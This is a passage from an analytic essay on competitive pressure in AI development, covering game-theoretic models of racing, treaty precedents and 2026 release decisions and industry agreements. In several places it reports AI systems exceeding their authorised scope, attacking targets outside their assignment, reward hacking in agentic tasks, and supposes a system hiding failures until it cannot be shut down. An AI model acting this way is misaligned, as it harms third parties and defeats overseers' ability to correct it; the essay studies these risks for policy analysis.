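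Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but says this doesn't show that AI systems will pursue it, let alone until humanity has permanently lost control. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would technically be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. The argument requires systems that care so little about people that they would be willing to disempower them to achieve their goals.

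Thorstad doubts that training will produce such systems. The usual examples of training gone wrong involve very simple programs, such as one trained to open chests with keys, which learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Language models understand what people want much better than such programs do. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cancer cure faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

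This last piece of evidence is weak, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it does when working on its own. In the Anthropic experiment on reward hacking, a model behaved well in ordinary conversation after safety training but still misbehaved in tasks where it had to act. But Thorstad is right that known failures are much less severe than an attempt to disempower humanity, and that the step from "somewhat misaligned" to "catastrophically misaligned" needs a separate argument. Competition could be part of that argument if hurried developers miss severe flaws as well as minor ones, but it can't show that severe flaws are common.

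His criticism does not apply to premise 2, although as a reviewer he had been the least convinced by it. Someone who accepts the criticism could still believe that competition will push developers to release every useful system they can build, and expect a long series of expensive accidents from which people recover.

### Carlsmith on holding back

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith returns to the question of whether developers have to race. He now works at Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, but says he speaks only for himself. He imagines two countries competing to build superintelligence. He supposes that the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if the first country wins, 60 per cent if its rival wins, and 10 per cent if neither rushes.

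If the rival is rushing, the first country should rush too, since winning means a lower risk and a world it likes better. If the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and Carlsmith says the first country may well prefer to wait. This makes the situation an assurance game, which Carlsmith calls a stag hunt, its other common name.

Whether the first country prefers to wait depends on how much it dislikes its rival. Suppose it gives extinction a score of 0, a surviving world under its own leadership 1, and a surviving world under its rival's leadership *v*. Suppose also that if both hold back and the world survives, the result is worth the average of the last two scores. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5, and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2. Restraint is better whenever *v* is above about 0.11, so the country should wait unless it thinks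 living under its rival's leadership would be almost as bad as extinction.

The calculation assumes that both countries believe the risks are real. Carlsmith warns that a government that doesn't believe this will rush regardless of what its rival does, and won't want an agreement. He also warns against assuming that the other side will never hold back, because a country that acts on this gives its rival a reason to race.

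Carlsmith describes two ways a developer can hold back alone. If it is ahead, it can use its lead to do safety work, which he calls "burning a lead", but only until the lead runs out. Otherwise it can drop out of the race, which may reduce the pressure on others but leaves the remaining developers to create the danger. He is comparatively hopeful about regulating competition between companies in one country. He thinks a company whose product might kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those required for nuclear plants and airliners today, and that it should be illegal to proceed without approval from a neutral third party. In the example of the company and its rival, such a law would stop the rival from taking the 20 points.

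Delay would also postpone the benefits of a safe superintelligence, which might cure diseases and help prevent other disasters. Carlsmith puts today's death rate at about 0.75 per cent a year and assumes a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes. Even if safe superintelligence would end both, he estimates that another year of waiting is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that would be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. The calculation assumes an ideal world in which everybody stops and starts together. In the real world, he worries most that enforcing a slowdown would concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage.

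### Three release decisions in 2026

Two companies have recently had to decide whether to release systems they considered dangerous. Carlsmith counts a system as deployed once it leaves the laboratory and begins to influence the world, so an initial release to only a few customers is still a deployment.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows both pressure to deploy and restraint. In August 2026 the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the level above High on its scale of hacking ability. It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, and two days later it began giving the model to a limited set of organisations. According to its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), paying ChatGPT users would get access within days. OpenAI reserved the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

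The UK's AI Security Institute had tested an earlier version with these safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. This is close to what premise 3 describes, a system with a serious flaw that is still attractive enough to release. But such an attack isn't necessarily an attempt to gain power, and customers get a version with the safeguards on. OpenAI evidently wanted to sell such a useful model. Its announcements don't show whether it feared a rival or would have done the same as a monopolist.

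OpenAI's next decision is a clearer case of restraint. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), by Reuters, it dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A developer that cared only about keeping up might have added more filters and released it anyway. However, OpenAI gave up less than it seems, since it still had Astra to sell and few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions. The decision also came after the company had paused training over its agents' behaviour. Carlsmith would expect a developer to hold back a system that openly fails its tests, and his worry is about systems that pass them.

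Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, earlier in the year, also shows restraint, because the company gave up customers it could have had. The model was certainly useful. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the model could complete tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours about half the time. Anthropic still chose not to sell it to everyone, so a model's usefulness doesn't always lead to general release. But a restriction like this costs a company least while nobody else is selling a comparable model, and it becomes harder to maintain once somebody is.

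In all three cases, the developer had noticed the danger and had something to lose by ignoring it. But a single company with a comparable model and weaker safeguards could make Premise 4 true, whatever OpenAI and Anthropic decided.

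## What each account assumes about coordination

A company that holds back a dangerous model makes the world little safer if a rival releases a similar one a month later. All six texts describe this problem, but they differ on whether rivals could agree to hold back.

| Text | Who would have to agree | What stops them | Is agreement possible? | When is it too late? | What the author would change |
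|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Companies at home, states abroad | Weak regulators; no authority above states | Yes, though it is hard | No fixed point, but it gets harder once the danger is close | Norms and institutions, starting in calm times |
| Christiano, 2019 | States that use AI | He considers only states that brake alone | Not discussed | Part I has no clear moment; in Part II, once society can't recover from many systems failing together | Mainly how developers train AI |
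| Bostrom, 2019 | States and, for some weapons, everybody | Weak policing and weak global governance | Sometimes, but not reliably today | When someone invents the wrong technology | Policing and global governance |
| Critch, 2021 | Company boards and governments | Slower companies lose business; countries compete to attract companies | Yes, if people get better at bargaining | When people depend on companies they can't shut down | The pressure itself, and research on cooperation |
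| Christiano, 2021 | Chiefly the United States and China | Fear of military irrelevance | Yes, and it may be the easiest way out | When people can't tell whether their rules still work | Any of several things, from better alignment to early deals |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Everyone able to build the systems | Most of the harm falls on others; some developers are reckless | Partly, depending on the industry | When people can't regain control | Nothing specific, since he is estimating a risk |

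In several of these accounts, agreement is easiest before the danger is obvious. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want governments to start coordinating at a time of "relative calm and stability", because otherwise they will have to argue about how to negotiate as well as what to do. In Christiano's scenario, Americans could most easily have slowed down during the boom, when they still understood the machines but had little visible reason to stop.

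### Four conditions and two treaties

Zwetsloot and Dafoe are the most hopeful of these writers, though they don't suggest that cooperation is easy. They set four conditions for norms on AI: states need to see the problem in roughly the same way, agree on which actions are unacceptable, have technology that can detect violations, and have enough political power to make threats of punishment believable.

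Suppose two governments want to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. They have to agree that automation is the danger, and then decide whether a system that only recommends a launch breaks the rule. They need a way to inspect each other's command centres, which neither will want to open. Each also has to convince the other that it would punish any violation it found. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that states could meet all four conditions and still fail.

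They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as precedents for nations holding off the destabilising effects of a technology "at least for a while". They don't examine either one, but both fit their conditions fairly well.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972 to limit defences against nuclear missiles. A state with good defences could strike first and then stop the few missiles its victim had left. Each side also expected the other to respond to such defences by building more missiles, so both faced the same problem. They allowed each other two defended sites, and cut this to one in 1974. Satellites could spot the large radars that missile defence needed, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

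No court could punish a violation, but the injured side could build its own defences or leave at six months' notice. In 1983 the Americans discovered that the Soviets were building a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk. They protested for years, and in 1989 the Soviets admitted the breach and agreed to take the radar down. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew because it wanted defences against other countries.

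Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. It lists harmful chemicals and sets dates for phasing them out. Countries report their own production, but scientists can check these reports by measuring the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen when they should have been falling. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. Members restrict trade in the chemicals with non-members, and rich members help poorer ones pay for the phase-out.

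Both treaties cover things an outsider can detect, such as a radar the size of a building or a gas in the atmosphere. A large data centre is also visible, but satellite images can't show whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or train a dangerous model. The makers of ozone-damaging chemicals could sell substitutes, whereas a company that gives up its most capable model may have nothing comparable to offer. The missile treaty is the closer match for a race between two powers. It shows that rivals can keep an agreement for thirty years without a world government, and that one of them can end it when its interests change.

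### Which game each author describes

Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma need some penalty to keep them careful, while rivals in an assurance game need only enough trust. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's conditions suit a prisoner's dilemma because they include punishment. But they also think cooperation becomes possible when leaders realise that structural risks are collective and that everyone can gain from dealing with them. That reason for hope suits the easier assurance game, since both sides in a prisoner's dilemma may fully understand this and still go fast.

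In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, a state that prefers peace to a successful attack is in an assurance game, although it must trust its rival a great deal to hold off attacking. His example of drivers who each do a little harm is a prisoner's dilemma with millions of players, since each driver gains by burning fuel whatever the others do. A world government could solve both problems, but only the drivers need one authority over everybody. Two states might avoid war through better-protected weapons or a friendlier relationship, as Bostrom recognises. His case for strong global governance is therefore weaker for a contest between two states than for a danger that very many people can create.

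Christiano's 2019 claim that a state that slows down alone will fall behind fits either game, because a player who is careful alone gets the worst payoff in both. In an interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, he says that if AI does most work far better than anything else, people who dislike its effects have no good way to opt out alone. He thinks this "might be a very hard coordination problem". These people may also be unsure whether things are going badly.

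Christiano is more hopeful about a danger with an obvious remedy, because campaigners could at least ask for something specific. If they can say only that everyone should be scared and perhaps do less, he expects each developer to reply that someone else would do it worse. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's terms, people would share a worry without having agreed on a limit.

In Christiano's 2021 story, governments do set limits, and their treaties work for years. Their weakness is that governments leave the monitoring to machines. The story suggests making Zwetsloot and Dafoe's third condition stricter, so that people must also be able to check the monitors. If the two governments foresaw the ending, they would probably be in an assurance game, since neither wants to lose control to machines. But they see growth, new homes and a rival, so they act as if in a prisoner's dilemma.

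Critch's company boards are in a prisoner's dilemma. Any board that resumes checking on its automated chief executive loses business unless the others do the same. A contract with penalties could solve this, if competition law allowed it. The contract would also have to bind newcomers, or a company that never signed it could outgrow the rest. The successionists in his later forecast are closer to the deadlock, because they have no reason to negotiate an end to a race whose result they accept.

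Coordination affects several of Carlsmith's premises but doesn't settle any of them. A developer that gains from a release while others bear most of the harm is in a prisoner's dilemma with its competitors. In his later essay, two countries that both fear extinction are in an assurance game. These views are compatible, because companies may be in a prisoner's dilemma while their governments are in an assurance game.

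### What makes cooperation likelier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, look for ways to change the conditions under which companies compete. They define cooperation as companies keeping up an acceptable level of work on safety, security and social effects, while remaining free to compete in everything else.

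They start from a general version of the payoff table. Let *p* be the chance, in one company's view, that the other will be careful. The company should be careful too if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

where *a* is its score if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone goes fast and *d* if both go fast. Each part of the formula gives them a factor that favours cooperation. "High trust" means a larger *p*. The other four change the scores, and so change how much trust a company needs. The assurance game from earlier, where *a* is 3, *b* is 1 and both *c* and *d* are 2, requires more than 50 per cent.

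| Factor | What it means | Example of a change | Trust needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Mutual care is worth more | *a* rises from 3 to 4 | 33% |
| Low exposure | Being the only careful one hurts less | *b* rises from 1 to 1.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Being the only fast one pays less | *c* falls from 2 to 1 | 33% |
| Shared downside | Mutual haste is worse | *d* falls from 2 to 1.5 | 33% |

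In a prisoner's dilemma, where *c* is 4, trust doesn't help until something else changes. Of these factors, reducing the advantage of going fast alone helps most directly, because lowering *c* to 2 turns the dilemma into an assurance game.

Protecting a careful company from loss can even backfire. Suppose a government compensates any company that is careful alone, raising *b* to 2.5. Each company now does best by being careful if its rival goes fast and by going fast if its rival is careful. It should be careful only if it thinks its rival is less than one-third likely to be careful, so more trust makes it less careful. Askell and colleagues exclude games of this kind from their general rule.

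Like Carlsmith, they think regulation, lawsuits and customers keep drug companies from racing to the bottom on safety. They expect these forces to be weaker for AI because customers can't easily tell how safe a system is, much of the harm may fall on other people, and the damage from a disaster could exceed what a company can pay. A company can also move to a country with looser rules.

They are somewhat more optimistic about self-regulation, though it may require government backing. They compare two American examples, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the nuclear industry inspects its own plants. They report that people generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One possible reason is its agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor the scheme and impose meaningful sanctions on plants that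 ignore the inspections.

Repeated dealings also help, since a company that cuts corners can expect others to stop cooperating later. But if AI progress is fast enough for one company to gain an unbeatable lead, the contest is closer to a single round, and a promise of future cooperation provides little incentive. A long takeoff is therefore better for bargaining as well as for research.

The analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues admit that it may not, because latecomers can learn from the leader's mistakes and build on its research. They also recognise that companies can be more or less careful, can cut safety unintentionally, and may disagree about whether someone has kept a promise. A 2018 OpenAI pledge that they quote illustrates the last difficulty. The company said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close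 to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Such a pledge could reduce the fear of losing, but OpenAI would still have to decide which rivals met that description and whether they were close enough to AGI.

### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

Grace (2022), who takes the danger of AI very seriously, offers the strongest challenge to pessimism about AI races. *Let's think about slowing down AI* argues that people treat AI as an arms race without checking whether the incentives are those of an arms race.

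In her version of an arms race, a player loses 1 point by building, and a player who builds alone takes 10 points from the other. Each player is always better off building, though both would be better off if neither built. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything, in which case each player loses 10 points. With a 50 per cent chance of disaster, a player who builds alone expects to lose 1 point, two players who both build expect to lose 6 each, and a player who holds back while the other builds expects to lose 10. If neither builds, neither loses anything. Each player now does best by copying the other, which makes this an assurance game.

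Her numbers also show where one game turns into another.

| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Best reply to a rival that holds back | Best reply to a rival that builds | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 45% to 90% | Hold back | Build | Assurance game |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back | No reason to race |

Few people think the danger is as high as 45 per cent, but that threshold assumes extinction is only ten times as bad as the cost of building, a ratio Grace says is invented and wrong. If a disaster means losing 100 points instead of 10, the assurance game begins at about 8 per cent. The upper threshold stays at 90 per cent, because a player whose rival is building faces much the same disaster whether or not it builds too.

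Grace also built a rough model in which players divide their effort between speed and safety, and each side's safety research partly helps the other. In one example, the rival puts no effort into safety, and a player who puts everything into safety has no chance of winning. That player should do it anyway, because it brings the rival halfway to a safe system. Grace doubts that her models are very good, but she claims that sensible assumptions can favour either speed or caution, so nobody should assume that racing is right. She restates the point in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), claiming that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish player. *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post that credits her, argues that most public discussion still takes the dilemma for granted.

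Her other argument is that people have held back or slowed many valuable technologies out of caution or on ethical grounds, including nuclear power, geoengineering, human cloning and the genetic modification of people. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have reached similar positions on cloning and genetic modification without an explicit treaty. Chinese authorities, for example, imprisoned a man who had edited the genes of babies.

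Grace therefore thinks coordination can be much more ordinary than a world government. Almost nobody eats sand, even without enforcement, because people know it would be bad for them. If AI is dangerous enough, good information might similarly remove much of the need for enforcement. Social disapproval and similar laws in different countries could also help.

These precedents are good evidence that restraint is possible, but a weaker guide to what will happen with AI. A country that bans human cloning does not fall behind its neighbours within a few years. A ban on drug trials applies to every company selling in the same market, so none of them has to be careful alone. Nuclear weapons are closer to AI in what they offer a state. Most countries have done without them, but nine have them, including the main rivals in the AI race.

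The game also depends on what the players believe. Grace reports a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. That range straddles the 8 per cent threshold, so two researchers who roughly agree about the danger could still be in different games. A government that thinks the danger is 1 per cent is in a prisoner's dilemma on either set of numbers, even if the true figure is 50 per cent. Grace argues that people are easier to convince than specialists assume, and says that strangers she talks to are often already worried. But a single builder with unusual beliefs could still be enough to cause a disaster, and she accepts that good information would not deal with people who are irrational or have unusual values.

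Others doubt that slowing down would help even if it were possible. Steven Byrnes expected regulation to fail because voters and businesses like technology, and feared that campaigning for it would turn AI researchers against people who work on safety. Rohin Shah worried that computing power would keep improving during a slowdown, which could make it easier for a later misaligned system to take over. Grace answers Byrnes that many AI researchers don't want to endanger the world either, and that people outside the safety community could do the campaigning. Shah's point is harder to dismiss, though a slowdown that also limited computing power would partly address it.

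### How much pressure the stories need

In 2021 Clarke and Martin compared seven stories of AI takeover, including those by Christiano and Critch. They sorted the stories mainly by speed, by whether one system or many took over, and by the systems' goals. Their comparison also shows that the stories depend on competitive pressure to different degrees.

Clarke and Martin reason that badly aligned systems cause accidents early, which gives people a reason to stop. In Part I of Christiano's 2019 post, AI systems pursue measures that stay fairly close to what people want, so there are few alarming failures, and ordinary commercial pressure may be enough to keep people from stopping. In his 2021 story, the systems fool people more easily and cause more trouble along the way. Clarke and Martin think somewhat stronger pressure, or faster progress, is needed to explain why nobody stops in time. The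 companies in Critch's story pursue a still cruder goal, which Clarke and Martin describe as output. This should cause more and worse accidents, so his story requires the strongest pressure.

This test is useful, and it counts more against the Production Web than against Christiano's stories. But the number of accidents also depends on how far ahead the systems can plan. A system that can predict that an accident would get it shut down will avoid causing one until people can no longer shut it down. Martin added that small disasters might not help anyway, because they could damage the trust and institutions people need to cooperate.

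A survey by Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett found little agreement about which scenario to fear. They surveyed 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, before Critch and Christiano published their 2021 posts. Supposing that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, the 75 who replied estimated the chance that each of several scenarios was responsible.

| Scenario | Median probability |
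|---|---|
| One hostile system quickly takes over the world | 10 to 12.5% |
| Influence-seeking systems fail together (Christiano's Part II) | 10 to 12.5% |
| Systems pursue easily measured goals (Christiano's Part I) | 10 to 12.5% |
| AI worsens a war between people | 10 to 12.5% |
| Someone deliberately misuses AI | 10 to 12.5% |
| Something else | 20% |

Respondents disagreed widely, even though the medians were similar. Every scenario got 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent, while 64 per cent of respondents gave at least three of the scenarios 10 per cent or less each. Their confidence was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6.

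Since entering the field, 69 per cent of the survey's respondents had become less worried about a single hostile system. This fits the shift towards the scenarios Christiano and Critch describe, but it doesn't show how much weight respondents gave to competition. A researcher who thought competition was behind every risk could have divided her answer among all the listed scenarios, because competition might rush the developers of a single system, start a war or push companies into using poor metrics. In addition, the survey covered people who had chosen to work on these problems, and 60 of those invited didn't answer.

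### The agreements of 2026

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, companies and governments tried several kinds of agreement within three weeks. This is some evidence that an alarming incident can get rivals talking quickly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's conditions help show how far these attempts got.

| | Common definition | Agreed line | Monitoring | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
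| Anthropic and OpenAI's pledges | Largely, between the two | None on speed | Outside evaluators | Loss of reputation |
| White House accord | Partly | On how companies supervise themselves | An outside auditor | None in law |
| US–China dialogue | At an early stage | None | A channel for incidents, without inspections | None |

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), by the news agency ANI, he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged to match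 that commitment.

Two players in an assurance game might build trust this way, with one taking a step whose risk it can accept and the other copying it. Evaluators could also tell each company whether its rival is taking precautions, which is the most useful kind of information. But neither company promised to go slower, and Amodei's proposal for the whole industry still needs the companies that didn't join. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), by ETV Bharat, reports that Meta's chief executive implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed to his own company's delay of a model. On that view, each company can manage its own risks, so Meta and Anthropic don't yet define the problem the same way.

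Meta joined the White House accord on 29 September, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It therefore includes more companies than the September pledges and gives an outsider a role in checking each company. But its rules cover how a company supervises itself, and a company could follow them while developing AI as fast as before.

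The accord's main weakness is its lack of effective punishment, because it is voluntary and has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*, 2026). At present it resembles the chemical industry's programme more than the nuclear one. Trump promised to appoint someone to oversee it, and an overseer with the power to fine companies would bring it closer to the nuclear model. But on the day of the signing he also vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026), so companies have little reason to expect severe penalties.

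The United States and China are at an earlier stage. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The difference may be only diplomatic, but the governments will need to settle whether they are discussing superintelligence or AI in general before they can agree on a limit.

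The incident channel could be valuable even without one. In a crisis like Critch's flash war, it would give two governments a chance to discover that a reported attack had not happened, if the machines acted slowly enough for them to use it. It would not slow a race. Technical cooperation might help build up to that. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* argues that work between rivals on the safety of sensitive technologies could help manage the risks, as it has in the past, but that states should first weigh the risks of cooperating.

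The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also began with talks between governments that distrusted each other. The talks opened in November 1969 and produced a treaty in May 1972. Missile defences changed slowly enough that the technology was still much the same when the negotiators finished, but AI may change too much in two and a half years for negotiations of that length.
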